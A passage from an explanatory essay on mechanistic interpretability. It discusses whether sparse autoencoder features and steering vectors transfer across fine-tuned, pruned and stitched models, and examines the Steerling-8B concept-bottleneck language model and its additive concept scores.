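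Evidence on whether sparse autoencoder features carry over from one model to another is mixed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on four tasks and ran the same autoencoder before and after. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations never fell below 0.96, but in a late layer the similarity between the feature strengths fell to 0.557 on one task. The two figures can differ this much because an autoencoder first subtracts a constant vector from the activations. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting (10, 0) they point in opposite directions. High similarity between raw activations therefore does not guarantee that a feature-level explanation still holds.

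In *DLM-Scope* (2026), autoencoders trained on a base model worked about as well on its instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that the effect of removing weights depended on the pruning method. An existing autoencoder failed to explain 1.1 per cent of the variance in the activations of the original Gemma model. After pruning removed half the weights, this rose to 2.4 per cent with one method and 7.7 per cent with another. Both tests measured reconstruction, and an autoencoder can still reconstruct activations well even if some of its features have become active on different inputs.

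Steering vectors lose more of their effect when transferred between models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained on instruction-tuned or mathematical versions of a model gave the base model between 28 and 74 per cent of the improvement it got from its own vectors. If two models have no common ancestor, researchers first have to fit a map from one activation space to the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted such a map between two Gemma models of different sizes and used it to transfer vectors that change the language of the answer. These vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

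### When transfer fails

If universality turns out to be mostly false, researchers could explain each important model separately, as Olah and colleagues proposed. Trott argues that even if automated tools made this quick, researchers would still need a theory to describe how the resulting explanations resemble each other. A more immediate difficulty is that automated searches can find several valid circuits in one network, so each model would need repeated searches and ablations. Developers would also have to repeat the work after retraining, though an explanation of the earlier model would save effort by suggesting which components to test first.

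The other response is to choose the form of the explanation before training. Rudin argued for readable models instead of opaque ones, mainly for tabular data. Madsen and colleagues apply a related idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the approach because it offers the model through its Clarity platform.

They began by building a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or gradient descent, and labelling the training text with them. Between the transformer and its output, they inserted a module that represents the text in terms of concepts. The score of a possible word y is then exactly

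ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. The model also learns by filling in masked words. Researchers can therefore mask an input word to measure its importance without putting the model in a situation it never met in training.

Madsen and colleagues argue that this "constrains the Rashomon set". In the earlier notation, they replace the class F with a smaller class whose members all have this module. By design, every run uses the same concept library, the same rule that contributions add up to the score, and the same mask for a missing word, but the weights can still differ.

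This fixes the form of an explanation but not its content. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 5. In one run, "football" might contribute 3, "sport" 1 and the unexplained part 1, while in another, "football" might contribute 1 and "sport" 3. The labels specify which concepts are present in a passage, but not how much each should add to a word's score. When two concepts usually occur together, training may leave the split between them undetermined, as it did with two equal inputs. The module also includes concepts without predefined labels, which could differ between runs too.

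Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can carry information that isn't in its label, such as a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. They promise answers to specific questions about the output, not an account of every neuron or attention head. The transformer below the module could still use different circuits in different runs to complete a sentence about Anna and Tom.

The model is still usable despite the constraint. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. After instruction tuning, it fell further behind the best of them, scoring 33.6 against 55.4 on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

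Madsen and colleagues infer stability across training runs from the design, and their main results are about scale and performance, not agreement between seeds. Researchers could test the claim directly by training several copies with different seeds, giving them the same passages, and comparing how much each concept contributes to the same words.
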